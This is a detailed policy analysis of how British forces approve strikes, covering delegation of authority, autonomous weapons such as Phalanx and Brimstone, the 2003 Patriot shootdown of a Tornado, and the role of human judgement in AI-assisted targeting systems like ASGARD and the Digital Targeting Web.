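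The file now goes to the person with target engagement authority, who can approve this kind of attack. In the example, she is a brigadier. She can approve the strike, refuse it, ask for more surveillance or wait to see whether the enemy moves the launcher out of the village (decision 9). If the expected harm exceeds her limit, she can refuse the strike, but only someone more senior can approve it. She has probably not studied the original satellite pictures, but she can question the intelligence officer who has.

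The brigadier approves a strike to take place between 03:00 and 03:30. At 02:58 the operator of a surveillance drone sees two people carrying a stretcher past the launcher and tells the aircrew to hold fire (decision 10). By 03:10 the people are inside the clinic and the road is empty, so the crew fires the missile. If the two people had carried the patient into the barn beside the launcher, the facts on which the brigadier based her approval would have changed, and the crew should have refused to fire and gone back to her.

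Afterwards, analysts judge whether the missile destroyed the launcher and whether it hurt anyone, and may recommend another attack (decision 11). That attack would need its own approval, partly because rescuers might now be near the wreck.

The MOD is much weaker at this last step than at the earlier ones. Its study found no central register of civilian harm or of allegations that British forces had caused it. Specialists check each allegation against strike records and dismiss most of them, but the MOD does not systematically record the allegations or why they were dismissed. Many of the consultant's interviewees thought the absence of credible allegations showed how well the earlier checks worked. This is weak evidence, because an organisation that does not track allegations cannot easily learn from the ones it wrongly dismissed. It would also struggle to tell whether software had made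 its harm estimates better or worse.

### When there is less time

The staff had a day because the launcher was under repair. If it had just arrived and was likely to leave within 20 minutes, they would have had to make similar decisions much faster. British soldiers could have shot back without consulting the staff if the launcher's guards had fired on them.

| What happens | Type of decision | Who decides | Time available |
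|---|---|---|---|
| The launcher stays in the village for repairs | Deliberate targeting | A commander with authority for that target, after full staff work | Often days or weeks |
| It arrives during the operation and will soon leave | Dynamic targeting | A commander on duty with delegated authority, who consults the advisers available | Minutes or hours |
| Advancing troops come across it unexpectedly | Combat engagement | The commander on the spot, within the rules of engagement | Seconds or minutes |
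| Its guards open fire on the troops | Self-defence | The soldiers under attack or their immediate commander | Seconds |

A dynamic strike depends heavily on earlier preparation. Twenty minutes may be enough if the clinic is already on the no-strike list, lawyers have advised on similar targets and specialists know what each weapon would do to nearby buildings. It may not be enough to discover a clinic that opened last week. According to Tollast and colleagues, commanders may also choose to accept more risk for targets they have only a brief opportunity to strike, which the forces call time-sensitive. So a commander might refuse to strike a launcher 80 metres from the clinic on one day but approve the strike on another, when there is less time to act.

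In a combat engagement, the attack is too urgent for either deliberate or dynamic targeting. NATO excludes close combat from its targeting procedures, and those procedures do not limit the right to self-defence against an attack that is under way or imminent. Belgium formally objected to a diagram in AJP-3.9 because it appeared to show that the law of armed conflict does not cover some acts of self-defence. The objection is sound, because soldiers who return fire in self-defence do not need permission but must still follow that law, for example by sparing a clinic as far as they can.

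Since an attack in self-defence bypasses the approval process, commanders need to define self-defence narrowly. A parked launcher is not attacking anyone. If its crew raised the missile towards a British camp, a drone pilot could reasonably argue that an attack was imminent. That argument would be much weaker if the launcher were driving along a road, even though it might fire the next day.

### How authority reaches a commander

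NATO's doctrine is to delegate control "as low as is reasonably possible". The North Atlantic Council, where member governments are represented, gives authority to the alliance's supreme commander in Europe, who passes it down. But national laws still apply, and governments keep control of some approvals. The country where NATO is operating must also consent to targeting on its territory, so if the village were in Estonia, Estonia would have to consent.

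*The Report* of the Iraq Inquiry describes Britain's plan for its own chain of authority in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Geoff Hoon, then defence secretary, would approve the proposal, and Admiral Boyce, the chief of the defence staff, would issue a directive to Lieutenant General Reith. Authority would then pass to Air Marshal Burridge, and from him to Air Vice-Marshal Torpy, who commanded the British air contingent. Torpy could therefore approve some attacks without contacting Hoon first, but only within limits that Hoon had accepted. The directive also exempted certain targets, including Saddam Hussein and his two sons, from Britain's method of estimating collateral damage.

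Ministers may approve a particular strike after seeing the evidence for it, or they may approve a type of target and a level of risk in advance and leave individual strikes to commanders. In the second case, the defence secretary might never hear of the launcher, even though his or her decision allowed the brigadier to attack it. Tollast and colleagues write that ministers and senior officials cannot delegate decisions on some very sensitive targets. The decision to strike near a clinic might be one of these, depending on the expected harm and the directive.

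The public cannot tell exactly which decisions ministers keep. The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2025) concerned JSP 398, the MOD's policy on rules of engagement, from which the ministry had withheld passages about targeting directives. The requester took the letters "PM" in a diagram about authorising force to mean "prime minister". Similar diagrams in later documents appeared to have "PGM" instead, and he wondered whether authority had moved to someone else. The Commissioner found nothing in the withheld passages that would help to answer this. "PGM" is a common abbreviation for a precision-guided munition, so the letters may never have referred to a person.

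Allies in a coalition may disagree about what their commanders can approve. Suppose the launcher's crew put a command post inside the clinic while doctors were still treating patients there. Under AJP-3.9, forces may attack a site on the no-strike list only if its protected function has ceased, so a hospital that still treats patients keeps its protected status. The United States entered a reservation to this passage, arguing that military use makes such a building a military objective and that the enemy could otherwise shield a command post by putting it in a working hospital. American commanders would still have to consider the harm to patients, but they and British officers could disagree about whether the clinic was a possible target.

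### Hundreds of strikes a day

Ministers and senior officers became used to being closely involved in individual strikes during the campaigns against terrorist groups. Tollast and colleagues write that planned operations in those campaigns might take place only once every few weeks, with dynamic strikes several times a day. In a war against Russia, British and allied forces might have to deal with hundreds of targets a day while the enemy jammed their communications. The researchers conclude that authority for most strikes, especially those on targets that appear during an operation, would have to be "devolved to mid-level or even junior commanders in the field".

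The researchers based this on public documents and on conversations and interviews with officials, service personnel, experts and people in industry. UK Defence Journal reported that the paper was the first in a series on the Digital Targeting Web. Four companies with defence business, Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales, supported the project, and RUSI said it kept its independence. Such companies could benefit if readers concluded that Britain needed faster targeting systems. However, the researchers criticised the programme's approach to safeguards and warned against expecting too much from it, which makes the paper harder to dismiss as advertising.

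Interviews are a good way to learn how officials expect authority to change, but they cannot show how well junior commanders would use that authority. The MOD's study supports part of the argument, because its interviewees also questioned whether forces could keep up the same scrutiny in a large war. However, the study did not recommend that junior commanders approve strikes.

How quickly people must approve strikes depends on how long the targets stay in place, as well as on the number of strikes. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, some reports counted nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, or about one every 48 seconds. But the attackers drew on information gathered over decades, and a commander can approve a fixed target, such as a bunker, days before an aircraft bombs it. Launchers that move every hour leave much less time. If 300 of them appeared over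 24 hours, a single approving officer would have to decide on one about every five minutes. If ten officers were on duty at a time, each would have about 48 minutes per launcher.

Delegation can therefore give the approver more time, and a junior commander may also know the village better than a general. But the ten officers would need ten sets of advisers or would have to share a few. They might also apply different standards, so that one would refuse a strike near a clinic and another would approve it. A captain who sees only his own sector may not know that a colleague plans to attack the same launcher, or that headquarters wants to follow it back to its depot.

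Tollast and colleagues think that the existing process can accommodate delegation, but that habits will be harder to change. Ministers would have to accept political responsibility for strikes they had not seen in advance, or at least define the limits more precisely. They may be reluctant. One MOD official told the researchers that damage now appears on social media immediately and leads people to demand answers from ministers. Ministers might respond by permitting less risk just when commanders wanted more freedom. Delegation on this scale is also partly a choice about how to fight, because a force could instead attack fewer targets, particularly if many of the strikes would do little to win the war.

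In the planned strike on the launcher, a brigadier had a day to decide, with a lawyer, a recent harm estimate and an intelligence officer she could question. In a larger war, a captain might have 90 seconds and a screen showing coordinates, a recommended missile and a score of 94 per cent, and the clinic might be missing from his map. Breeze was concerned about this kind of approver, whose view of the situation depends on information that an algorithm has already analysed and filtered.

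In both cases, a minister could truthfully tell Parliament that a human had approved the strike. The captain's approval would even meet the strict definition of a human in the loop. To find out whether the safeguard had weakened, MPs would have to ask what rank the approver held, what he could see and how long he had to decide.

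## Weapons that choose a target after a person has released them

The brigadier in the previous example approved an attack on one particular launcher, but British forces also have weapons that people can release without knowing exactly what they will hit. In automatic mode, the Phalanx gun picks out missiles approaching a ship, and the Brimstone missile can search an area for vehicles. Both can meet the MOD's requirement for human involvement if people set suitable limits in advance. In May 2026 a minister suggested that Britain should be able to take people out of the loop "when required", because its adversaries would not care about keeping them in.

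### Phalanx and Brimstone

| | Phalanx in automatic mode | Brimstone searching an area |
|---|---|---|
| What people decide beforehand | When to switch the mode on, and what counts as a threat | Where the missile may search, and for what |
| What the weapon decides | Which incoming objects to fire at, and when | Which vehicle to strike |
| Who can stop it | A supervising sailor, if there is time | Probably nobody after launch |
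| Type of target | Missiles and other airborne threats | Vehicles |
| Area | A short distance around the ship | The area that the crew programmed |
| Duration | As long as the mode is on | The missile's flight |
| Civilians at risk | Usually few on the open sea | Depends on the area and how recently someone checked it |

The Navy rotates its Phalanx guns between warships and Royal Fleet Auxiliary support ships, according to Watts, and each gun can reportedly track up to six targets at once. Michael Horowitz oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote American policy on autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he told Schneider that if too many missiles are about to hit a ship, an operator can switch on an automatic mode, in which an algorithm aims and fires at them by itself.

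The MOD can easily defend this case. Few civilian objects fly straight at a warship as fast as a missile does, the gun has a short range, and the crew can switch the mode off when the attack ends. These limits would protect civilians less well in a harbour or near a busy airport, so a setting appropriate in mid-ocean might not be appropriate there.

The supervising sailor is a weaker safeguard than the limits. Watts, who has studied air defence systems in many countries, found that their operators had changed from active controllers into passive supervisors. Some appeared to have lost track of the situation and of how the system was choosing its targets. A sailor in that position may not realise that the gun is about to fire at the wrong target, even with the authority to stop it.

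Brimstone is harder to justify because it attacks ground targets, where there are usually more civilians. British forces first used the Dual Mode version in combat in Afghanistan in 2009, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology. In one mode, it homes in on a laser spot, so a person can mark the exact target. It can also find a vehicle by itself within a preset area.

Suppose a drone has found eight tanks on a road, with a village three kilometres further on. The crew can program the missile to search only the stretch of road where the tanks are. They do not know which tank it will hit, but this hardly matters if all eight are lawful targets. It matters much more whether a bus could drive into the search area and whether the missile could mistake it for a tank, and the crew has to consider both before launch. Horowitz gave a similar example of a missile that flies some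 distance, switches on its seeker and destroys the radar it finds. Nobody supervises it after launch, and the radar might be on the roof of a school.

Brimstone's short flight is one of its best safeguards, because what is on the road is unlikely to change much between launch and impact. But the same missile could be unacceptable if the crew had only a rumour that there were tanks in the valley and programmed it to search the whole area. American policy draws a similar distinction, classing a weapon as "semi-autonomous" if it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups. A Brimstone fired at the eight tanks would seem to fit that description, but one fired into the valley would be closer to an autonomous weapon, even with the same software. Britain has no separate category for the first case and asks only what human involvement is appropriate.

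A munition that can wait over the battlefield lacks the safeguard of a short flight. Britain tried to acquire one called Fire Shadow, which underwent trials in the UK and Sweden between 2008 and 2011. Watts wrote that the Army planned to send it to Afghanistan in 2012, but doubts about its reliability ended that plan, and the MOD eventually cancelled the project at a reported loss of £95 million. Britain is now buying loitering munitions again, and with these weapons, how long a crew's information stays accurate will matter more than it does with Brimstone.

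### The Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down

Limits protect people only if someone has chosen them well. On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado after mistaking it for an enemy missile. The Ministry of Defence's *Flight Lieutenant Kevin Barry Main and Flight Lieutenant David Rhys Williams* (2003) announced the deaths of both crew members, pilot Main and navigator Williams.

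A person launched the Patriot missile after software had classified the aircraft as a threat, using criteria that people had programmed before the battery reached Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq. At 02:48 local time it was at nearly 18,000 feet and had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming directly towards them. Their system sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement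 allowed.

The Patriot computer misclassified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria were very broad, covering such missiles from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also found that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop the crew from shooting at a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.

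The crew's training made them less likely to notice the error. It had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which encouraged automation bias. They had practised against generic threats, with little attention to the specific threat from Iraq or to false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting is easier to recommend in hindsight, however, because it could have killed them if the target had been a missile.

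The crew also had very little information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The board described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that the crew were working largely alone. It considered that they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without an electronic reply, if they had been able to see the wider picture of the aircraft around them.

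That reply should have come from the Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system, which answers coded signals from friendly forces. All coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, possibly because poor communications had made them hard to obtain. The battery could still send requests in the encrypted Mode 4, and the board concluded that a Mode 4 reply from the Tornado would have prevented the attack.

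The Tornado did not respond because its IFF had a fault that the crew did not know about. Ground staff had tested Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times during the flight. But the board found no firm evidence that the IFF had responded to any request during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure, which did not always trigger a cockpit warning.

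Airspace planning also contributed. A US-led coalition centre in Saudi Arabia was responsible for co-ordinating the airspace. The Tornado crew followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base, but planners had set these without considering where the Patriot batteries were or which areas their missiles covered. The procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF could not help a crew who thought theirs was working. The board also found the instructions on flying without IFF misleading.

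Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Each safeguard had relied on another. The broad criteria were less dangerous as long as friendly aircraft identified themselves, the procedure for a failed IFF depended on a cockpit warning, and the Patriot crew depended on the criteria. A force could easily repeat this pattern with an autonomous weapon by accepting a loose target profile because an operator would be watching, and then showing the operator only the weapon's own classification.

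The board's published recommendations included research into failures of the Tornado's IFF and closer co-ordination over airspace between planners and the people running operations. The head of RAF Strike Command added that controllers should check every aircraft's IFF after take-off, and that the cockpit should show a warning for every type of failure. The RAF could not rewrite the Patriot criteria, because the system was American. The board recommended that British liaison officers follow up on what the United States did after its own investigation.

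### Taking the human out "when required"

In late May 2026, Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told a reporter after a drone industry summit in Riga, Latvia, that he always maintained "there must be a human in the loop", but that Britain also needed "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". He argued that Britain's adversaries would not care about having a human in the loop. The Financial Times reported the remarks in *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. They were not a statement to Parliament and did not change the policy.

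Carns insisted his views were consistent with existing policy. "We have strict rules and regulations," he said, "we'll stick to them". He pointed out that some British missiles could already "fly forward and identify targets and strike them". He did not name a missile, but Brimstone fits the description.

His claim is correct if he meant that some weapons may attack without a person approving each target. The 2022 policy allows this if people set suitable limits in advance. The first half of his remark goes further than the policy. If a human must always be in the loop, Brimstone's search mode breaks that rule.

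His claim is wrong if he meant that people could be absent altogether. Under the policy, there "must be" context-appropriate human involvement, with no exception for emergencies or ruthless enemies. The Financial Times reported that some officials wanted to make human involvement optional, which would contradict the policy unless ministers changed it. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the newspaper that no British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions. She warned that removing them could put significant pressure on the law governing responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians.

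It also matters who would decide that removing the human was "required", and when. Suppose a drone has a switch that lets it choose its own targets if its radio link fails. Under JSP 936, the project team would have to define people's roles in that mode, as it would for normal use. The team would need to test the mode, and the commander would need to set limits for it before take-off. If an operator flipped the switch during a battle without this preparation, it would be hard to call the remaining human involvement appropriate.

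The reason Carns gave does not help to decide such cases, because an enemy's willingness to use uncontrolled weapons does not make a British drone any less likely to hit a bus. An enemy that jams radio signals does change the context of an attack, because an operator may no longer be able to supervise the weapon.

The interview is also weak evidence of future policy, because the government's leaders soon changed. Drone Wars UK reports that by September Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and Britain had its third defence secretary of the summer.

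### The armed drones in the Defence Investment Plan

A month after Carns's remarks, the government announced more than £5 billion for drones and other autonomous systems over four years. MiGFlug's *The UK’s Drones Won’t Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026), an article on an aviation website, claimed that a line in the Defence Investment Plan allowed at least some future weapons to make targeting decisions without a human authorising each strike.

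The plan's sections on autonomy, AI, the three services and weapons contain no such line, and no promise that a person will approve each strike. The Ministry of Defence lists what it will buy and how much it will spend, and leaves the rules on human involvement to the policy frameworks it promises elsewhere in the plan. The 2022 policy also applies to the new weapons, so this omission does not amount to permission.

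Project NYX is the plan's clearest example of an armed autonomous drone. The Army will spend £220 million on up to 24 drones to fly alongside its Apache attack helicopters by 2030. The UK Government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces* says their tasks will include reconnaissance, precision strikes and electronic warfare, and it does not mention human approval either.

An earlier Ministry of Defence announcement, *British-based firms lead the way for Apache helicopter support drones*, described the NYX drones as "fully autonomous", but added that a human would continue to make all decisions "which result in the use of weapons". The ministry had chosen Anduril, BAE Systems, Tekever and Thales to develop designs, and planned to select up to two companies in autumn 2026 to build prototypes.

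"Fully autonomous" is confusing here, because ministers also use it for the weapons they have promised not to develop. In the NYX announcement, it seems to mean that the drones fly and gather information without the Apache crew having to control them directly. The plan creates a similar problem by paying for "armed autonomous drones". This is compatible with the assurance about armed autonomous aircraft in the 2022 air power doctrine only if "autonomous" means something different in the plan and the doctrine.

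The promise about NYX is stricter than the general policy, but it is still ambiguous. Most people would take it to mean that someone, in the helicopter or elsewhere, approves each shot. On a looser reading, a person could just decide to send the drone into an area with permission to attack any tank it finds, since that decision also results in the use of weapons. Even on the stricter reading, the crew could approve the launch of a missile that then chose between several vehicles. The MOD could settle this in its requirements for the prototypes by specifying whether a person must approve the target, the launch or both.

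The plan includes other systems that might choose targets, but the word "autonomous" does not show that they will, because the plan also uses it for uncrewed minehunters. At least £210 million will go on long-range munitions and attack drones that fly one way and destroy themselves. If such a drone flies to the coordinates of an ammunition depot, a person has chosen the target, as with a cruise missile. If it flies to a district and looks for air defence vehicles, it works much more like Brimstone, but its flight is longer, so the situation has more time to change.

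The MOD also plans to spend £300 million starting an autonomous jet programme, with a demonstrator in the air by 2030. A new AI taskforce, with £100 million over four years, will work on projects that include swarms of uncrewed systems. It is particularly difficult for a person to approve each target individually when a swarm attacks. If 40 drones each found a possible target within the same minute, one operator would have a second and a half for each. The MOD would have to provide more operators, slow the attack or rely on limits set in advance.

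### The military case for going further

The best military argument for letting weapons choose their own targets is that an enemy can cut the link to the operator. Radio signals can also reveal where a drone or its pilot is. Semafor reported that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose targets when Russian jamming prevents people from controlling them. The Financial Times described one such Ukrainian drone, the Saker Scout, which uses computer vision to locate and strike infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment.

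Autonomy can protect the operators too. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Human vs. Machine* describes how a Russian drone unit, Rubicon, has hunted Ukrainian drone crews behind the front line. One brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its operators in a week. An army short of soldiers therefore has reason to want drones that need less attention from people near the front.

But jamming does not always require a machine to choose the target. Suppose an operator has identified a tank on a video link, and the link fails when the drone is 500 metres away. If the drone has already locked on to that tank, it can finish the attack on the target the operator chose without searching for another. Forces can also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect, though the cable limits their range. The argument for letting a machine choose is much stronger when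 the link fails before anyone has found a target, because the drone must then either search by itself or abandon the mission.

Jamming can also make autonomous weapons more dangerous. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility struck one in Latvia instead, and Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials quoted by the Financial Times said one theory in the Latvian military was that jamming had disrupted the drones, which then locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. This was only a theory, but a force that expects jamming has to test what its weapons attack when they are jammed, as well as whether they can keep flying.

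A weapon with no communications link is immune to jamming, but the missing link also means nobody can call it off. The Russian drone that struck at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, killing three civilians, had no radio antenna. Ukrainian investigators concluded that it had chosen its final target itself, according to a New York Times report cited in TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*. If a British commander sent a similar drone over a city, it would be hard to argue that preset limits gave people enough control.

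Speed is a second argument, and its strength depends on the type of attack. The government says 700 offensive drones a day were in the air at the height of the Iran conflict. If 30 of them approached a base at once, its defenders might not have time to approve each shot, so a system like Phalanx would be easy to justify. But if a supply lorry will be on the same road for the next 20 minutes, a commander has time to look at it. A force may still want to strike it within seconds so that it can attack more lorries that day, but the reason would be efficiency, since waiting for a person to approve the attack would not put anyone's life at immediate risk.

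Speed also carries risks. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology described a wargame by the RAND research organisation in which widespread AI and autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, partly because decisions were made faster. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* objects that the legal duties to take precautions and spare civilians require human judgement. The objection is less persuasive against Phalanx, whose crew can make most of the judgement in advance, than against a drone searching a town.

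Carns's point about adversaries has some merit. If Russian weapons could strike without waiting for approval and British ones could not, British soldiers might die because of the delay. The MOD would then need to show that the delay protected somebody. But Watts warned in 2023 that each side can end up building more autonomous weapons because it expects the other to, and then treating the resulting build-up as proof that it was right. Britain also still has duties to civilians under the law of armed conflict, even if an enemy ignores its own.

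British forces have their own reasons to want control over their weapons. The Patriot battery killed two allies, and the drones that hit Latvia did damage in a country that supports Ukraine. A senior American special operations officer quoted by Semafor wanted troops to be careful that AI "will deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". Military personnel may also have doubts. In a 2019 study of 197 MoD personnel, 37 per cent had a generally negative view of the armed forces using robots that make their own decisions through machine learning, and 34 per cent a positive one, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology. The sample was small, and attitudes may have changed since the war in Ukraine.

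Sir David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has changed his mind about autonomous weapons. In 2014, a University of Birmingham commission he chaired doubted whether they could distinguish civilians from fighters or apply the rule of proportionality. In 2026, after Carns's remarks, he told the Guardian that AI could now give weapons a moral framework, while people kept control in some form. Mail.ru's *Будущему оружию с искусственным интеллектом потребовался моральный кодекс* retells the interview in Russian. Omand thought software could assess the same things as a drone operator, such as whether the target is lawful, whether it has been correctly identified and whether civilians would die.

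Such software would be a useful extra safeguard, especially if it made a weapon abandon an attack on detecting civilians. But it could act only on what the weapon's sensors detected and the information its designers and commander had given it. A drone's sensors might identify a tank and count the people beside it, but they could not detect that the crew had agreed to surrender an hour earlier, and if the drone's communications link had failed since then, nobody could send it that information.

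## AI-assisted targeting in ASGARD and the Digital Targeting Web

Phalanx and Brimstone automate choices within a single weapon. British forces also want software to do much of the work between finding a target and firing at it, whichever weapon they use. The Army is developing this through ASGARD, and the MOD intends the Digital Targeting Web to do the same across all the services. Both are meant to support decisions, so a person should still order each strike. But officials have told companies to "assume automation", and their descriptions of that person's role are hard to reconcile with each other.

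### From sensor to strike

In an example from the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), a ground radar detects what may be an enemy tank, and a commander learns through the network that a reconnaissance drone is nearby. The drone confirms the tank's position, and the system matches the tank to the best weapon in the area, which might be another tank, an armed drone or artillery.

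Targeting software first has to combine information from satellites, drones, radars, soldiers and equipment that picks up enemy signals. Engineers call this fusion, and it includes working out which reports concern the same object. If a satellite photographs a vehicle at 06:00 and a drone films it 300 metres down the road at 06:20, the commander should see one vehicle that has moved. Fusion can make weak evidence look strong. An analyst might write a report from the satellite picture, and an ally might send another report based on the analyst's. If the software counts the picture and the two reports as three separate sightings, the commander will be more confident in the identification of the target than a single picture justifies.

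In *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), a UK government document for companies that might build parts of the web, the MOD says it wants tools that let users trace information back to its source, which would help to expose this mistake. It also wants software to identify targets automatically and present them to users, and it describes machine learning that ranks them by risk and mission objectives. Such a ranking may combine the confidence level of a match with the importance of the target. A possible headquarters with a 60 per cent match could then rank above a supply lorry with a 95 per cent match. That may be sensible, but a commander who sees only the order of the list could mistake the first entry for the most certain one.

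Matching a target to a weapon is a legal decision as well as a tactical one, because commanders must take feasible precautions in choosing weapons. A program that ranks weapons only by speed could recommend the nearest gun even if a small missile fired from further away would endanger fewer civilians.

Software can also choose where sensors look next. Dstl's *Building the Digital Targeting Web* describes algorithms that create surveillance tasks and assign them to drones and other sensors as targets appear or equipment becomes free. It calls this Reactive ISR (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance).

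A person then approves or refuses the attack, and the weapon's crew carries it out. But the approval step can easily be left out, as in POST's tank example, which ends when the system has picked a weapon. In another of POST's examples, people at a headquarters confirm that drones are approaching a British base and order an RAF jet to shoot them down. POST was only illustrating how the network might connect things, so the omission in the tank example proves little about the MOD's plans.

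Tollast and colleagues describe a version in which nobody approves the target. A drone investigates something that a satellite has detected, then instantly sends the coordinates to an artillery unit. Gunners might still load and fire, but unless they knew what was at the coordinates, nobody would have judged whether it was a lawful target. The British requirement covers "weapons which identify, select and attack targets", and the drone and gun do all of this together, though neither does alone. If the MOD applied the requirement only to separate pieces of equipment, it could avoid the requirement by connecting them. It would make more sense to treat the connected equipment as one weapon whenever nobody makes a decision between the detection and the shot.

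### What forces have tested and what the MOD has promised

The government announced the Digital Targeting Web in May 2025 and pledged more than £1 billion towards it in the Strategic Defence Review the following month. The MOD plans to build the web from existing and new systems, including ASGARD, the Navy's Maritime Fighting Web and Nexus, which passes information between RAF aircraft and units on the ground. According to DSEI Gateway News' *UK outlines key requirements for Digital Targeting Web* (2025), early spending would focus on an architecture that links command, communications and surveillance systems across defence.

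ASGARD is the furthest along of the programmes shown publicly. The Army took a prototype to Estonia in May 2025 for NATO's Hedgehog exercise. The MOD showed the system to journalists that July, and Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* collects their reports. One report described AI-powered fire-control software, fast tactical networks and "semi-autonomous target recommendation tools". A drone, a radar or a human observer could find the target.

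| System | What has happened | What the government plans |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled drones that help an operator to locate and destroy ground targets | Forces used them in an exercise, Project Convergence, in 2024 | To use the lessons in the web |
| Reactive ISR | Dstl demonstrated it at a NATO event | Automatic tasking of sensors |
| AI agents that help staff in a headquarters | Dstl and its partners built a prototype | Faster planning and command |
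| ASGARD | The Army tried a prototype in Estonia in May 2025 | Upgrades continuing beyond 2026 |
| Digital Targeting Web | The MOD has begun to integrate existing systems | A basic version in 2026, delivery in 2027 and much faster targeting by 2030 |

The trials show that the parts can work together in an exercise, but they are much weaker evidence of how well people would control the system in a war. Dstl's account gives no error rates or figures for how often operators rejected a recommendation. Some problems are also hard to reproduce in an exercise, such as an enemy who transmits false radio signals to attract drones, or refugees whose cars the software mistakes for a military convoy.

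In January 2026 the MOD named 26 companies that would develop targeting software for the Army. According to Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code*, the contracts followed a July 2025 tender notice for work on the "'Decide' element of the target acquisition cycle". The notice concerned software to support decisions, and did not propose to let the software make them. Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting decisions would erode human oversight and "inevitably mean more civilian casualties".

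The outcome Cole predicts is not inevitable. If software cuts the preparation of a strike from an hour to ten minutes, officers could use some of the 50 minutes they save to look for civilians, and fewer people might die. Cole's prediction is much more likely to come true if they use all of that time to prepare five more strikes, and the people promoting these systems mostly talk about preparing more strikes. Tollast and colleagues mention a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, or about one every 29 seconds. Ukraine's digital ministry claimed that its comparable system, DELTA, supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025.

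Britain may not reach such numbers soon. In October 2025, RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* warned that complicated organisation, procurement and funding threatened the delivery dates. POST added that the Digital Backbone, the MOD's shared network and data services on which the web depends, was behind schedule. Noah Sylvia was more positive in RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published on 3 November 2026. He thought the programme had strong foundations but gaps in its implementation. He recommended tests at a realistic scale and more digital skills in the organisations that design, assure and operate the systems. A shortage of people who can assure the software matters because they would find out whether an operator could actually stop a bad strike.

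### Two meanings of "in the loop"

The Challenge Book sets companies six problems, from sharing data between networks to training staff. It is neither policy nor a full specification, and the MOD has left out secret details and intends to revise it. But companies will use it to work out what the MOD wants to buy, so its wording can influence a design well before anyone completes a risk assessment.

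One of its nine guiding principles is "assume automation; prove trust". Under this principle, designers should plan for "machine-speed operations" and earn users' trust through security and transparency. JSP 936 still requires the team to set out where people are involved. But a team that starts by assuming software will do every task may add people late in the design, with a screen and a time limit that suit the software.

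In the part on human-machine teaming, which is about shortening the targeting cycle, humans must "remain in the loop, augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this means people would assist with decisions but not take them. That contradicts the usual meaning of "in the loop" and would be difficult to reconcile with the legal duties of those who plan or decide on an attack.

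The MOD probably meant the opposite, that AI should augment people's decisions rather than take them. The use case beside the instruction supports this. In it, software identifies possible threats, ranks targets and gives commanders recommendations. Then "human operators validate AI outputs" to ensure they comply with the rules of engagement. Elsewhere in the book, decision-makers "authorise courses of action", and the instruction appears under a description of "human decision-makers" working with AI.

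So the sentence is more likely to be careless than sinister. It still needs correcting, because a company could quote it to justify a design in which nobody decides. Even after that correction, "validate" would be ambiguous. An operator might check only that the software has correctly identified the object on the screen as a launcher, or might consider whether to attack it, given what is around it and what the attack would achieve. The use case mentions compliance with the rules of engagement, which suggests something closer to the second. But it does not specify what the operator can see or how long the check should take, and it leaves unclear whether the operator or the commander makes the final decision.

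Other requests in the book affect how much the approver knows. The MOD wants to replace long documents about targets with maps, timelines and heatmaps that people can understand quickly. This could be an improvement, because few officers read 20 pages carefully during a battle. But a map might leave out an important detail from the document, such as that the last confirmed sighting was three weeks ago. The MOD does require users to be able to trace the information behind these displays, so approvers could still find such a detail if they had time to look.

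None of the book's requirements mentions civilians. The MOD asks for speed, reliable data and compatibility with allies, and it requires the AI to work within the legal framework for targeting. It does not ask companies to display hospitals, estimate civilian harm or recommend the weapon that would cause the least. Secret requirements may cover these functions. But companies compete to provide what a customer asks for, and the MOD could have added this request in one line.

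### Rules written as code and records that nobody can alter

The Challenge Book proposes some safeguards, including "policy-as-code", which turns written rules into instructions that a computer applies automatically. For example, lawyers and commanders might decide that any strike within 200 metres of a hospital needs a brigadier's approval. Programmers would build this rule into the system, which would then lock the approval button for anyone more junior.

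A rule written into software has clear advantages over one on paper. A tired captain cannot forget to apply it, and it applies in the same way in every headquarters. If ministers reduce the risk they will accept, programmers could update the rule everywhere within minutes. Writing rules as code would also force ministers to be precise about the limits they set.

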